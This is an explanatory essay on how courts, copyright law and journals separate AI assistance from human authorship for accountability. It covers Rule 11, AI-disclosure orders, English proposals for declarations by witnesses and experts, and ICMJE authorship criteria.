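# Where AI Assistance Ends and Authorship Begins for Accountability

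## What it means to be an author when AI has helped

An author, in the everyday sense, is the person whose name is on a piece of work. Courts, journals, schools and employers rely on that name partly for accountability, so that somebody must answer for the work and can be corrected or punished if it is wrong. AI has made the name harder to interpret. A lawyer may sign a brief that software composed, and a manager may explain in her own words a decision that software suggested. Institutions have responded with rules that treat some AI help as assistance and some as closer to authorship, but it is an open question whether those rules draw the line where the help makes the most difference.

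Most of this software runs on large language models, programs trained on a huge amount of text to produce new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to a note in *Judge AI* (2026), a case study of language models as judges, such programs produce answers through a process closer to prediction or calculation and do not actually make decisions.

### One grant application, four kinds of help

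Suppose an official at a public funding body must score a grant application out of 10 and write one page of reasons. The official's name goes at the foot of the page, so the official is the named author even if someone else or an AI wrote the words. AI could help in four ways.

In drafting, the official settles on a score, asks a model for a page that justifies it, and keeps, changes or rejects the text. Autocomplete, which offers the next few words as the official types, is drafting in small pieces. In editing, the official writes the page, and the model corrects the spelling or goes further and rephrases whole sentences. In critique, the official writes the page, the model comments on it, perhaps pointing out that the reasons ignore the applicant's budget, and the official decides what to change. A recommendation concerns the decision itself, because the official uploads the application,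 the model returns a score, and the official adopts it or doesn't.

In practice, these kinds of help overlap. An AI asked to tidy up a page may add a new argument, and a comment that the reasons do not support so low a score is a critique that also implies a recommendation to raise it. The distinctions still matter because institutions attach different duties to each kind of help.

The example is realistic. MIT Solve funds social ventures, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool its staff used to screen applications to its annual challenges. The tool estimated each application's probability of reaching the next round and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff had to decide only on the "To Review" applications.

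### Credit, ownership and the duty to answer

A name on a work serves three separate purposes. It gives credit, so that readers know whom to admire and employers know whom to promote. It helps settle ownership, meaning who may copy, sell or license the work. It also establishes who has to answer when something is wrong.

The official's page shows how separate credit, ownership and accountability can be. Nobody will win a prize for it, and the funding body, as employer, probably owns the text. But if the applicant complains that the reasons misstate the budget, the official has to explain. Accountability concerns only this duty to answer for the text, and journals refuse to list AI as an author mainly because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper.

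Who owns a text is a separate question from who is accountable for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains that American copyright protects only what a human being has expressed. Someone who asks a model for ideas or an outline and then writes the work herself keeps full protection. Prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output, because the user does not control how the system turns the idea into words or images. The Office tested this with a detailed prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe reading the newspaper. The image lacked the detailed wood that the prompt specified and included a stray human hand that it did not, and a second run gave a much different picture. The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that a person becomes the author of a machine's output by choosing to accept it. So far, the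 courts have left the human-authorship requirement in place. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that in March 2026 the justices declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright in a picture that his system had made on its own. The artist Jason Allen, who argues that his extensive prompting should count, was still waiting for a federal court's ruling in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). On the Office's reasoning, an official's written reasons may belong to nobody if they came from a single prompt, but the official must still defend every sentence.

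### Signing words that someone else wrote

Adopting someone else's words may not give a person copyright in them, but it is how people ordinarily become accountable for words they did not write. A Time magazine article on Washington's ghostwriters traces the practice back to Nero, whose tutor Seneca wrote his speeches, and describes legislators who kept ghostwriters on the payroll as "secretaries". *Ghostwriting by federal judges* (2023), a blog post, explains that politicians who use ghostwriters are politicians rather than writers, and that they take political responsibility for whatever appears under their names. Listeners want to know what a minister will do, and voters can hold the minister to it no matter who wrote the speech. Speechwriters are less comfortable with the practice. Pro Rhetoric's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* opens by conceding that the work "is and always will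 be ethically fraught", since one person writes what another will say.

Judges, too, often sign opinions drafted by their law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them. Dane (2020), who clerked for Justice William Brennan, takes this for granted in *Law Clerks*. The profession accepts it because the judge decides the case and can send the draft back. Lawyers are far less comfortable when the draft comes from one of the parties. Judge J. Skelly Wright warned other judges against signing whatever findings a lawyer gave them, because an advocate will state his own side's case as strongly as he can, and the appeal court then learns little about why the judge ruled as he did. In both cases the judge signs another person's words, but the reasons in a party's draft are shaped by that party's interest.

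Medicine has the best-known case of ghostwriting falling into disgrace. Drug companies paid professional writers to prepare journal articles, and academic doctors then signed them as authors. Readers took those names as a sign that independent experts had weighed the evidence, when a company with a product to sell had shaped the paper. The same problem arises wherever a name serves as evidence. Time mentions a man who got into trouble with the Patent Office for submitting a ghostwritten article in support of his case. *Academic ghostwriting*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, complains of a double standard in which the academic world treats ghostwriting as a serious problem while the wider world lets people in authority delegate their writing. It adds that students are well aware of both. The two standards may be more consistent than they look, because an essay is meant to show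 what the student can do, which is not the purpose of a minister's speech.

Names can also mislead by omission. *Ghostwriting by federal judges* recounts how Matthew Kacsmaryk, then a lawyer for a conservative legal group and later a federal judge, submitted an article to a Texas law review and afterwards attributed it to other people. Those people could answer for the article, but readers could not connect its views with the man who wrote it.

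In these cases, where the wording came from mattered little by itself. Ghostwriting was acceptable when the signer had decided the substance and could defend it, and when readers were not taking the name as evidence of independence or skill that the signer had not supplied.

AI fits this precedent imperfectly. A court can question and dismiss a clerk, and an employer can do the same with a speechwriter, but when a model helps write a text, the named author is the only person who can answer for it. The Copyright Office made a related point about art. It said that a person who commissions a human artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contribution, and it did not think that users of current AI systems have comparable control.

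### Influence, and how to measure it

If wording is a poor guide, we can look for influence, which is the difference between the result with the AI's help and the result the person would have reached alone. Nobody can observe both results for the same person at the same moment, so researchers instead ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask again. Psychologists developed this method to study advice between people, calling one the "judge" and the other the "advisor". Studies with AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

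A common measure is the weight of advice. It gives the fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person ends up travelling:

**weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it outright. Suppose the official reads the application and leans towards 4 out of 10. The model returns an 8, and the official settles on 7. The weight is (7 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4), or 0.75, so the final score is three parts AI to one part official. Even if the official then writes every word of the reasons unaided, AI has changed the score and quite possibly the grant decision.

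Now suppose a colleague sees the same 8, stays at 4, and has the model write the whole page defending the 4. The weight is (4 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0, although the AI wrote every word, because the formula uses only the scores. The weight would still be 0 if the page listed a weakness that the colleague had never noticed, giving the applicant a reason that nobody at the funding body had thought of.

A weight of 0.75 is high by the standards of this research. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them other students' estimates and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. In his sample question, the first estimate for the opening of the Suez Canal was 1905 and the advisor's was 1830. A student who then answered 1875 would have moved 40% of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. The students' average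 weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv attributes this to people being able to recall their own reasons for an answer but not see the advisor's. If he is right, people might well give more weight to a model's score that comes with fluent reasons than to a bare number from a stranger.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) report in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* that the average weight people give to advice is commonly 0.2 to 0.3. They argue that such averages blend separate behaviours, because people sometimes reject advice entirely, sometimes adopt it whole, and sometimes compromise. More recent forecasting experiments have found higher averages. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled calculation, which counts rounds with a wide gap between forecast and advice more heavily,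 put the human expert at 0.55.

The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first score. If the model also returns a 4, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even if the agreement made the official more certain. If it returns a 5, a one-point move counts as complete adoption. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore leaves out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, and caps the ratios at 0 and 1. A decision with a high weight can still be a good one. Advice made the answers in Yaniv's studies more accurate, and if the application deserved an 8, the official's 7 was an improvement.

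An official who sees the model's score before reading the application has no earlier answer of their own to compare with the final decision, so researchers need a separate group that works without AI to measure its effect. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. A comparison group can also contradict people's impressions of how much advice influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a donation after advice from an AI, advice from a human, or no advice. The two advised groups differed in how much they said the advice had changed their minds, but donations did not differ across the three groups. The official's own sense of what the AI changed is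 therefore weak evidence of its influence.

Even the official's unaided score is an unreliable baseline. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is often little correlation between individual reviewers' scores, so the score an application would have received without AI depends partly on who reviewed it.

### Two ways to draw the line

An institution can separate assistance from authorship with two kinds of rule. A use-based rule depends on which tool a person used or which task the tool did, such as "Declare any text that a chatbot generated" or an exemption for spelling checkers. An effect-based rule depends on whether the AI shaped the substance of the result, whatever the tool.

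Suppose the funding body required authors to disclose that they used AI whenever a model wrote any of the text. That rule would cover the colleague who kept the 4 but miss the official who went from 4 to 7. A rule requiring disclosure whenever AI changed the score would cover only the official who went from 4 to 7.

Use-based rules have the great advantage that people know whether they have complied. The official remembers opening the program, and the funding body may have a log. But using AI for a task is only a rough proxy for being influenced by it, and now that word processors and search engines include AI, a literal reading of such a rule covers almost everyone. Effect-based rules address the influence itself, but they depend on a comparison that the official cannot make with confidence and outsiders cannot check. A funding body could partly solve this by using the experimenters' method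 and requiring officials to record a score before they see the model's.

American copyright practice has long been closer to the effect-based end. In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, thought the crucial question was whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the work. His colleague Barbara Ringer added that the Copyright Office could not refuse a registration merely because somebody had used a computer. The Office's 2025 report keeps this view and bases the distinction on how a person uses a system rather than on what the system is. But copyright looks at the effect on expression. By that test, the official who changed the score from 4 to 7 wrote the whole page, and the colleague who kept the same score perhaps wrote none of it. The test is sensible for ownership but would be odd for accountability, because a rival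 who lost the grant would be complaining about the score.

Some institutions avoid deciding where AI assistance ends and authorship begins by holding the named author responsible for everything on the page, however it was produced. They may also require certification, a signed promise about the work, say, that the author has checked every citation. This makes clear whom to blame, but it gives a losing competitor no way to learn, for example, that AI help raised the winning entry's score from 4 to 7.

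## Court documents: lawyers answer for everything, witnesses must use their own words

In a law firm, a partner often signs a brief that a junior colleague drafted, and a solicitor writes out a witness's account for the witness to sign. A brief is an argument, so the court mainly needs to know who takes responsibility for it, whereas a witness statement is evidence and has little value if the account is really someone else's. Courts therefore treat AI differently in the two documents. Lawyers can generally use it as they please if they answer for the result, although some American judges also require them to disclose it. Witnesses in England may soon have to promise that AI did not contribute to the substance of their evidence.

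### What a lawyer's signature promises

In American federal courts, the signature gets its force from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer on the case must sign every claim, written motion or other paper, and someone without a lawyer must sign in person. Anyone who puts a paper before the court certifies four things about it:

1. It has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or driving up its costs.
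2. Existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious case for changing the law.
3. Evidence supports its factual claims, or probably will after further investigation, in which case the signer must mark those claims.
4. Any denial of the other side's facts has a basis in the evidence, or in a reasonable lack of information.

The signer vouches for all this only to the best of their knowledge, but must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. The rule is the same no matter who or what wrote the paper. A lawyer who sincerely believed a non-existent case was real is still in breach if a competent lawyer would have looked it up.

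An opponent who spots a breach must first send the signer the motion for sanctions and wait 21 days, and a signer who withdraws the paper in that time avoids the motion. A judge can also order the signer to explain the paper without a motion from the opponent. Either way, the signer has a chance to respond. The judge may then reprimand the signer, impose a fine or, if the opponent asked for sanctions, make the signer pay legal fees that the breach caused. The punishment must be no harsher than is needed to deter breaches, and the signer's firm normally shares the liability.

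Most of the worry about AI in court goes back to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases it cited. When the judge, Kevin Castel, demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named on the invented opinions.

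Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised the issue of sanctions himself, he needed to find bad faith, and he did so largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them. LoDuca was liable because he had signed the brief, even though he had neither written it nor used ChatGPT.

English lawyers have no Rule 11, but their professional codes forbid them to mislead a court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases involving fictitious citations. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and she denied that AI was the source. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. Dame Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before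 relying on it, even if someone else did the research. She compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. Possible consequences include a public reprimand, losing the case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a February 2026 interim report by a working group of judges and lawyers for the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales.

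Such a system can allow extensive automation. The Civil Justice Council describes Garfield Law, a firm whose AI platform produces simple court documents, including the particulars of claim that set out a claimant's case. The solicitors' regulator let the firm operate on condition that named solicitors remained accountable for its compliance with professional standards.

The signature works best against errors that somebody can find, and invented cases are the easiest kind. The opposing lawyers, the judge or a clerk can look each one up, and in *Mata* Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them. Slant is much harder to detect. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a model for the best grounds of appeal, and it gives three sound ones but omits a fourth that would have won. The lawyer checks every case and signs. She has not broken Rule 11, which requires only that the arguments in the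 paper are respectable, and the landlord's lawyers have no reason to mention the gap. Lawyers in both countries must tell the court about binding decisions that go against them, but no comparable duty covers a good argument that nobody on their side thought of. The tenant could sue her lawyer for negligence, but she would have to discover the omission first.

The Civil Justice Council makes a similar point about bias. Models reproduce errors and biases in their training data. These may be harder to spot than invented cases, and lawyers can unknowingly pass them on to the court. The lawyer would be responsible for the bias too, but only in theory, since nobody is likely to complain.

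### Disclosure on top of the signature

Some American judges have required more than a signature. In 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, began requiring anyone who used generative AI for legal research or drafting to disclose it in the filing, name the tool, and explain how they had used it. He later withdrew the requirement, but other judges have kept or added theirs. A tracker run by the law firm Ropes & Gray has recorded 224 entries for required disclosure or verification, 522 for suggested caution, and six for bans on AI.

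Courts differ considerably in what they require filers to disclose about AI. In the Northern District of Texas, Local Rule 7.2(f) requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, and filers must identify the particular passages only if the judge asks. A party who files a brief without the notice certifies that AI prepared no part of it. Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers from the start to disclose the use of AI, identify exactly which portions contain AI text, name the tool and explain its use, and certify that they have verified every citation.

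Judge Scott Palk of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma presents his *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* as an application of Rule 11. Under a standing order at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, lack of time or technical expertise will not usually excuse a breach. Judge Wendy Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida may strike a filing that lacks her certificate without considering its substance. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes the text of an order from Colorado.

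| Court or judge | When the duty applies | Must filers name the tool? | What filers must certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | AI helped prepare a brief | No | Nothing on accuracy beyond Rule 11 |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | AI helped prepare any filing | Yes | They have verified every citation to the law or the record |
| Judge Palk, Oklahoma | AI helped prepare any filing | Yes | They have checked every passage that AI drafted |
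| Northern District of Georgia order | AI assisted with a filing | Yes | They have independently reviewed the document, under penalty of perjury |
| Colorado order | Every filing, with or without AI | No | A person has reviewed any AI-drafted language, and the cases exist |
| Judge Berger, Florida | Every filing, with or without AI | No | The same, and the filing describes the cases accurately |

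Judge Berger's last requirement addresses a subtler error than inventing a case, which is citing a real case that does not support the lawyer's point. Her certificate and the Colorado one also cover language that AI drafted and a human later edited, so a lawyer cannot avoid certification by rewriting a model's draft in her own style. It is less clear whether they cover a paragraph that the lawyer wrote and a model rephrased sentence by sentence, because she could reasonably argue that AI edited the language and did not draft it.

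A lawyer may also use AI's research without using its wording. Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts* reproduces part of a ruling on a brief that two law firms prepared together. A lawyer at one firm used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who did not check the research. A special master, a lawyer appointed by the court to handle part of the case, noticed some invented material and raised it with the lawyers. They removed that material, but their revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors, and they did not tell him that AI had been used.

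Whether a rule would have required those lawyers to disclose their use of AI depends on which uses it covers. Judge Fuentes's order covered research explicitly. The wording in Texas, Pennsylvania and Oklahoma applies when AI helped to prepare the filing, which naturally includes research. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California has a narrower rule, which requires filers to identify a document if AI created or drafted its text and to keep records that would show which passages those were. A lawyer who takes three arguments from a model and writes them up herself would have nothing to record under his rule.

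Connecticut's state judges took a different approach in June 2026, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify any citation, legal authority or evidence that generative AI produced. The duty applies at whatever stage the output entered the work, even if AI wrote none of the prose. Rules specifically about research are still much less common. Ropes & Gray has recorded 52 entries for AI in research and 943 for AI in filings or drafting.

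In *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio forbids lawyers and unrepresented parties to use AI in preparing any filing, with fines or dismissal as possible penalties. The order exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from Google and Bing. This was a sensible line between looking things up and having a machine write when those services returned lists of links. They now produce AI summaries too, so a lawyer could read a model's analysis on an exempt service and still comply, while a lawyer who asked a chatbot to correct punctuation would violate the order.

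The orders also do not address critique separately. If a lawyer writes a brief alone, asks a model to attack it, and drops an argument because of the reply, the model has changed the case the court will hear. A rule about drafted language does not cover this, but a rule about preparation probably does, although the lawyer may not think of the critique as preparation.

The requirement has survived at least one constitutional challenge. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, decided in April 2026, the plaintiff argued that Colorado's certificate compelled him to speak, violated due process and equal protection, and intruded on his private preparation of the case. Judge Nina Wang rejected these arguments as without merit but gave little explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that courts already require lawyers to state how many words a brief contains and who paid for certain outside submissions,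 and nobody treats those requirements as free-speech violations. That seems right on free speech, but the ruling comes from a single trial judge considering her own court's order.

England's working group considered similar disclosure rules for lawyers and decided against them. Its interim report proposed that statements of case, which set out each side's claims, and skeleton arguments, which summarise the legal reasoning, should need no AI declaration if they name a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. The Civil Justice Council reasoned that it is becoming difficult to tell when a lawyer has used AI, as it spreads through legal software, and that a declaration could prompt further questions and delay cases. It added that naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. Judge Arteaga apparently doesn't share this last concern,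 since he requires filers to name the tool and certify every citation.

Most respondents to the consultation agreed with the proposal on lawyers' documents. The final report, published on 29 October 2026, kept the proposal and rejected a general duty to name AI tools (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). The group also opposed making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

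The English position has the clearer logic. If the lawyer must answer for everything, a judge can blame the lawyer for a bad argument without knowing where it came from. The American judges' best reply is that they know from disclosure where to look for invented cases before they rely on one. That justifies collecting warnings about accuracy, but the judge would not learn under either approach that a model had picked the arguments.

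### The witness's own words

A legal argument is no worse if a lawyer adopts it from a junior colleague, but a witness's account is valuable because it comes from her own memory. If she adopts a memory that somebody else supplied, the court doesn't get the evidence it wanted from her. English rules already require witness statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable.

The working group's interim proposal built on that rule. For statements intended for trial, a lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. The Civil Justice Council distinguished these uses from "administrative uses", such as spelling and grammar correction, transcription, formatting, and accessibility software. Statements for earlier hearings would need only a responsible lawyer's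 name.

New South Wales had already adopted similar rules. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, forbids using generative AI to produce the content of witness statements and affidavits (sworn written statements). It also forbids using AI to rephrase a witness's evidence, in almost the same words as the English proposal. Each statement must include a declaration that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI to write submissions but must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

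The English group changed its test in the final report. A witness of fact, someone who testifies about what they saw or did, would now declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group as focusing on "the result of such use" rather than the use or the tool. This rule is based much more purely on AI's effect than the American orders are.

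Two small edits show how the interim and final tests differ. Suppose a witness tells her solicitor, "He came at me and I think I fell over," and a model changes this to "He ran at me and knocked me down." Both tests catch this edit because it strengthens the evidence and changes its substance, making the account more certain and blaming the man for the fall. Now suppose she says, "I was dead scared," and the model writes, "I was extremely frightened." The interim test catches this as rephrasing, but the final test probably does not, although the words are no longer hers.

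The final wording also covers more in another respect. Before she writes anything, the witness might ask a chatbot what usually happens in a collision like hers, and come to remember the other car braking late. She could then write every word herself. AI would surely have influenced the content, though it would be a stretch to argue that AI had generated it. The group wants to keep evidence in the witness's own words, but this example shows that doing so may not protect her memory from the chatbot's influence.

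The interim proposal had the lawyer sign the declaration, and the lawyer would at least know what software the firm had used. Carolino reports that the final version has the witness sign it instead. A witness may not know whether her solicitor's program rephrased her answers, and she is in a poor position to judge whether a chatbot changed her recollection. Legal Futures reported that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers raised another objection during the consultation. The association agreed that AI should make at most basic corrections to trial statements, but pointed out that the documents a witness relies on may have come from AI. A claimant who refreshed her memory from an AI summary of a meeting might then be unable to sign honestly.

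A ban on AI rephrasing looks a little strict, because a model that makes a witness's account firmer may be doing only what solicitors have long done. Solicitors usually prepare witness statements, and in England's specialist business courts the practice direction allows a lawyer to take primary responsibility for the drafting, as long as the content does not go beyond the record of what the witness said. George Leggatt, the judge in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), thought this process was bad for memory. He observed that the lawyer drafting a statement knows which points matter to the case, and that the witness has usually just read the documents.

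There are still reasons to treat a solicitor's edits differently from an AI's, since a solicitor who embellishes evidence risks her career and a court can ask her what the witness originally said. The Civil Justice Council worried that AI-assisted statements could mislead because no general rule obliges lawyers to keep notes or recordings of the interview, but the same gap affects statements that solicitors polish by hand. A duty to keep the recording would let a court compare the witness's first account with the signed one, whoever or whatever had changed it, even if the witness hadn't noticed the change. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes a summary of the consultation in which the working group recognised that many of the concerns about AI were not new.

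A criminal case in the same article shows why a first account is useful. Partway through a rape trial in Lewes, it emerged that the only prosecution witness had prepared with AI. A document on the witness's phone summarised the night in question, then gave cross-examination-style questions with suggested answers. The trial judge regarded this as coaching, which English law does not permit, and halted the case. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a new date for the trial. The witness had given their main account in a recorded police interview long before using AI, so only the answers under cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could also see everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually happens in private.

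Like the first estimate in the experiments on advice, the recording gave the jury something to compare with what came later. The proposed declaration would not have helped, because the AI had shaped the rehearsal, not a written statement. Lady Justice King, one of the appeal judges, nevertheless said that courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing with AI, and suggested that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding the evidence.

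### Experts, whose opinions may include AI's work

Expert witnesses fall between lawyers and ordinary witnesses. They give opinions, and they may properly rely on software, laboratory tests or other people's research, so a ban on AI would make little sense. But courts listen to them for their independent judgement, and opponents must be able to test how they reached it. A 2025 survey of 525 experts by Bond Solon, a legal training company, found that 20% had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

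Under the interim proposal, experts would have to explain any AI use beyond administrative tasks and identify the tools. The final recommendation is that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of a report, with enough detail for the court and the other side to test it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, expects the declaration to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Smith urged experts to start disclosing immediately. She thinks the main danger is that experts will outsource their opinions and lose their independence.

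Her advice was necessary because these were still recommendations in November 2026, and the committee that writes England's civil procedure rules would have to put them into effect. For now, experts and witnesses work under the existing rules, and a judge who dislikes how an expert used AI can give the report less weight.

That happened in *Cornwall Council v M* (2026). An independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help produce an assessment of a parent, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. So reports that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence considerable weight. The problem was AI's influence rather than a false citation, so the case is close to the test that the working group now wants. The consequences fell on the family and the court as well as the expert, because the report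 was meant to help decide who would look after the children.

In the American case *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), an expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation used AI in preparing a declaration that cited two nonexistent academic articles. The court refused to consider his evidence, as Mosby recounts in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*. His expertise made no difference because he had vouched for sources he had not checked.

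The hardest question is what to do when AI influences an expert without writing a sentence. In a lawsuit over pollution risks at a fuel terminal in New Haven, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, hired the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert against a Shell company. She worked with a computational scientist, Alexander Kaurov, who used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to filter documents. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find everything relevant to a question. The model's lists helped determine what she read, and the instructions it was given, called prompts, determined what went on the lists.

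In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts that Oreskes or her team had used to produce the report. Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a post by a legal research company, explains that he added a second reason to the magistrate's. Federal rules already require an expert's report to set out the basis for each opinion, and he held that prompts used to choose her documents were part of that basis. So the duty to disclose them arises with the report, before an opponent asks. The foundation had until 18 December to comply, but its team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

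This takes disclosure much further than the working group did in its interim report, where it found it hard to see why experts should always have to disclose using AI for research or to extract material from a large collection of documents. The group's final wording could cover the New Haven case, since a search that filters out awkward documents certainly influences an expert's opinion. Judge Oliver's ruling does not bind other courts, but it addresses a form of influence that the American orders on drafting would not cover. With the prompts, Shell's lawyers can ask which documents a differently worded search would have found, and whether Oreskes would have reached the same view after reading them.

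### People without lawyers

The arrangements for lawyers assume that the person responsible has a licence to lose. People who represent themselves in court, called litigants in person in England, have no such licence. They may have no adviser but a chatbot and no way of knowing when it is wrong. The Civil Justice Council accepts that they will inevitably use AI, and that discouraging them could make it harder for them to get justice.

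American courts generally hold unrepresented people to the same duties as lawyers. Rule 11 covers anyone who signs a paper, and Judge Palk and the Connecticut judges explicitly include unrepresented people. So does the *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which requires every filing to state whether AI helped to prepare it. However, an unrepresented person may not have access to the databases a lawyer would use to verify a case. In *Essandoh v. Capital One Bank*, the judge questioned the plaintiff in April 2026 about inaccuracies in his part of a joint report, and he admitted that he had relied on generative AI. FindLaw's *Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the judge admonished him and then set disclosure and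 certification requirements. Ropes & Gray has recorded 154 entries in which courts imposed consequences on parties, compared with 194 for lawyers or their firms.

England has relied more on questions from judges. Under guidance issued in October 2025, English judges who suspect that an unrepresented person has used a chatbot may ask about it and what checks the person made, and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. The working group's remit did not cover unrepresented people or judges' own use of AI. In its interim report, the group noted that a declaration might at least alert a court to possible errors, though people could ignore a requirement to make one. By October it was recommending that the Council and the rule committee urgently consider guidance for unrepresented people.

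Such guidance could tell people what to check, but it would not train them to recognise a weak argument. Unrepresented people have always made honest mistakes about the law, with or without AI, and judges do not rely on their submissions as they rely on a lawyer's. But AI has increased the amount of text that one person can produce. Legal Futures reports that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a strict page limit for litigants in person when they set out their cases, to help judges who are struggling with claims drafted by AI.

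## Journals: who may be an author and what help must be declared

Readers learn from the names on a research article both who did the work and who answers for it. A court, by contrast, can accept a brief that somebody else wrote, provided a lawyer signs it and takes responsibility for it. An AI system that did much of the work is therefore a harder problem for a journal than for a court. Most journals refuse to name AI as an author and ask the human authors to declare the help they had, but they disagree about which kinds of help need declaring.

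### Four conditions for a name on the paper

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has met all four of these conditions:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
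2. They drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

Authors do not have to check every part of a paper themselves, but they should know which colleague is responsible for each of the other parts and have confidence in that colleague's work. People who meet only some of the conditions for authorship are acknowledged instead. Raising money, supervising a research group or editing the language is never enough on its own, so a program that only corrected the English would not qualify even if it were a person.

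ICMJE also tries to stop senior researchers from using the conditions to shut out junior ones. Anyone who meets condition 1 must get the chance to help with the draft and approve the final version. A doctoral student who designed the study can therefore expect to be invited to become an author, while a model that did the same work is only mentioned in the text.

### Does the argument against AI authors work?

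ICMJE excludes chatbots because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every author must be able to take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.
2. A chatbot cannot take that responsibility.
3. Therefore, a chatbot cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows, so any doubt must be about the premises, and whether premise 2 is true depends on what taking responsibility involves. If it means correcting mistakes, a model can often do that once someone points them out. If it means explaining how the work came about, a model can produce an explanation, though this may be a fresh guess rather than a record of what happened. If it means being held to account, a model cannot be, because it has no job or reputation to lose and nobody can reprimand it in a way that matters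 to it. Pennock (2026) uses this last sense in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* to argue that AI systems capable of doing research independently still cannot be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible. On that reading, premise 2 is hard to dispute.

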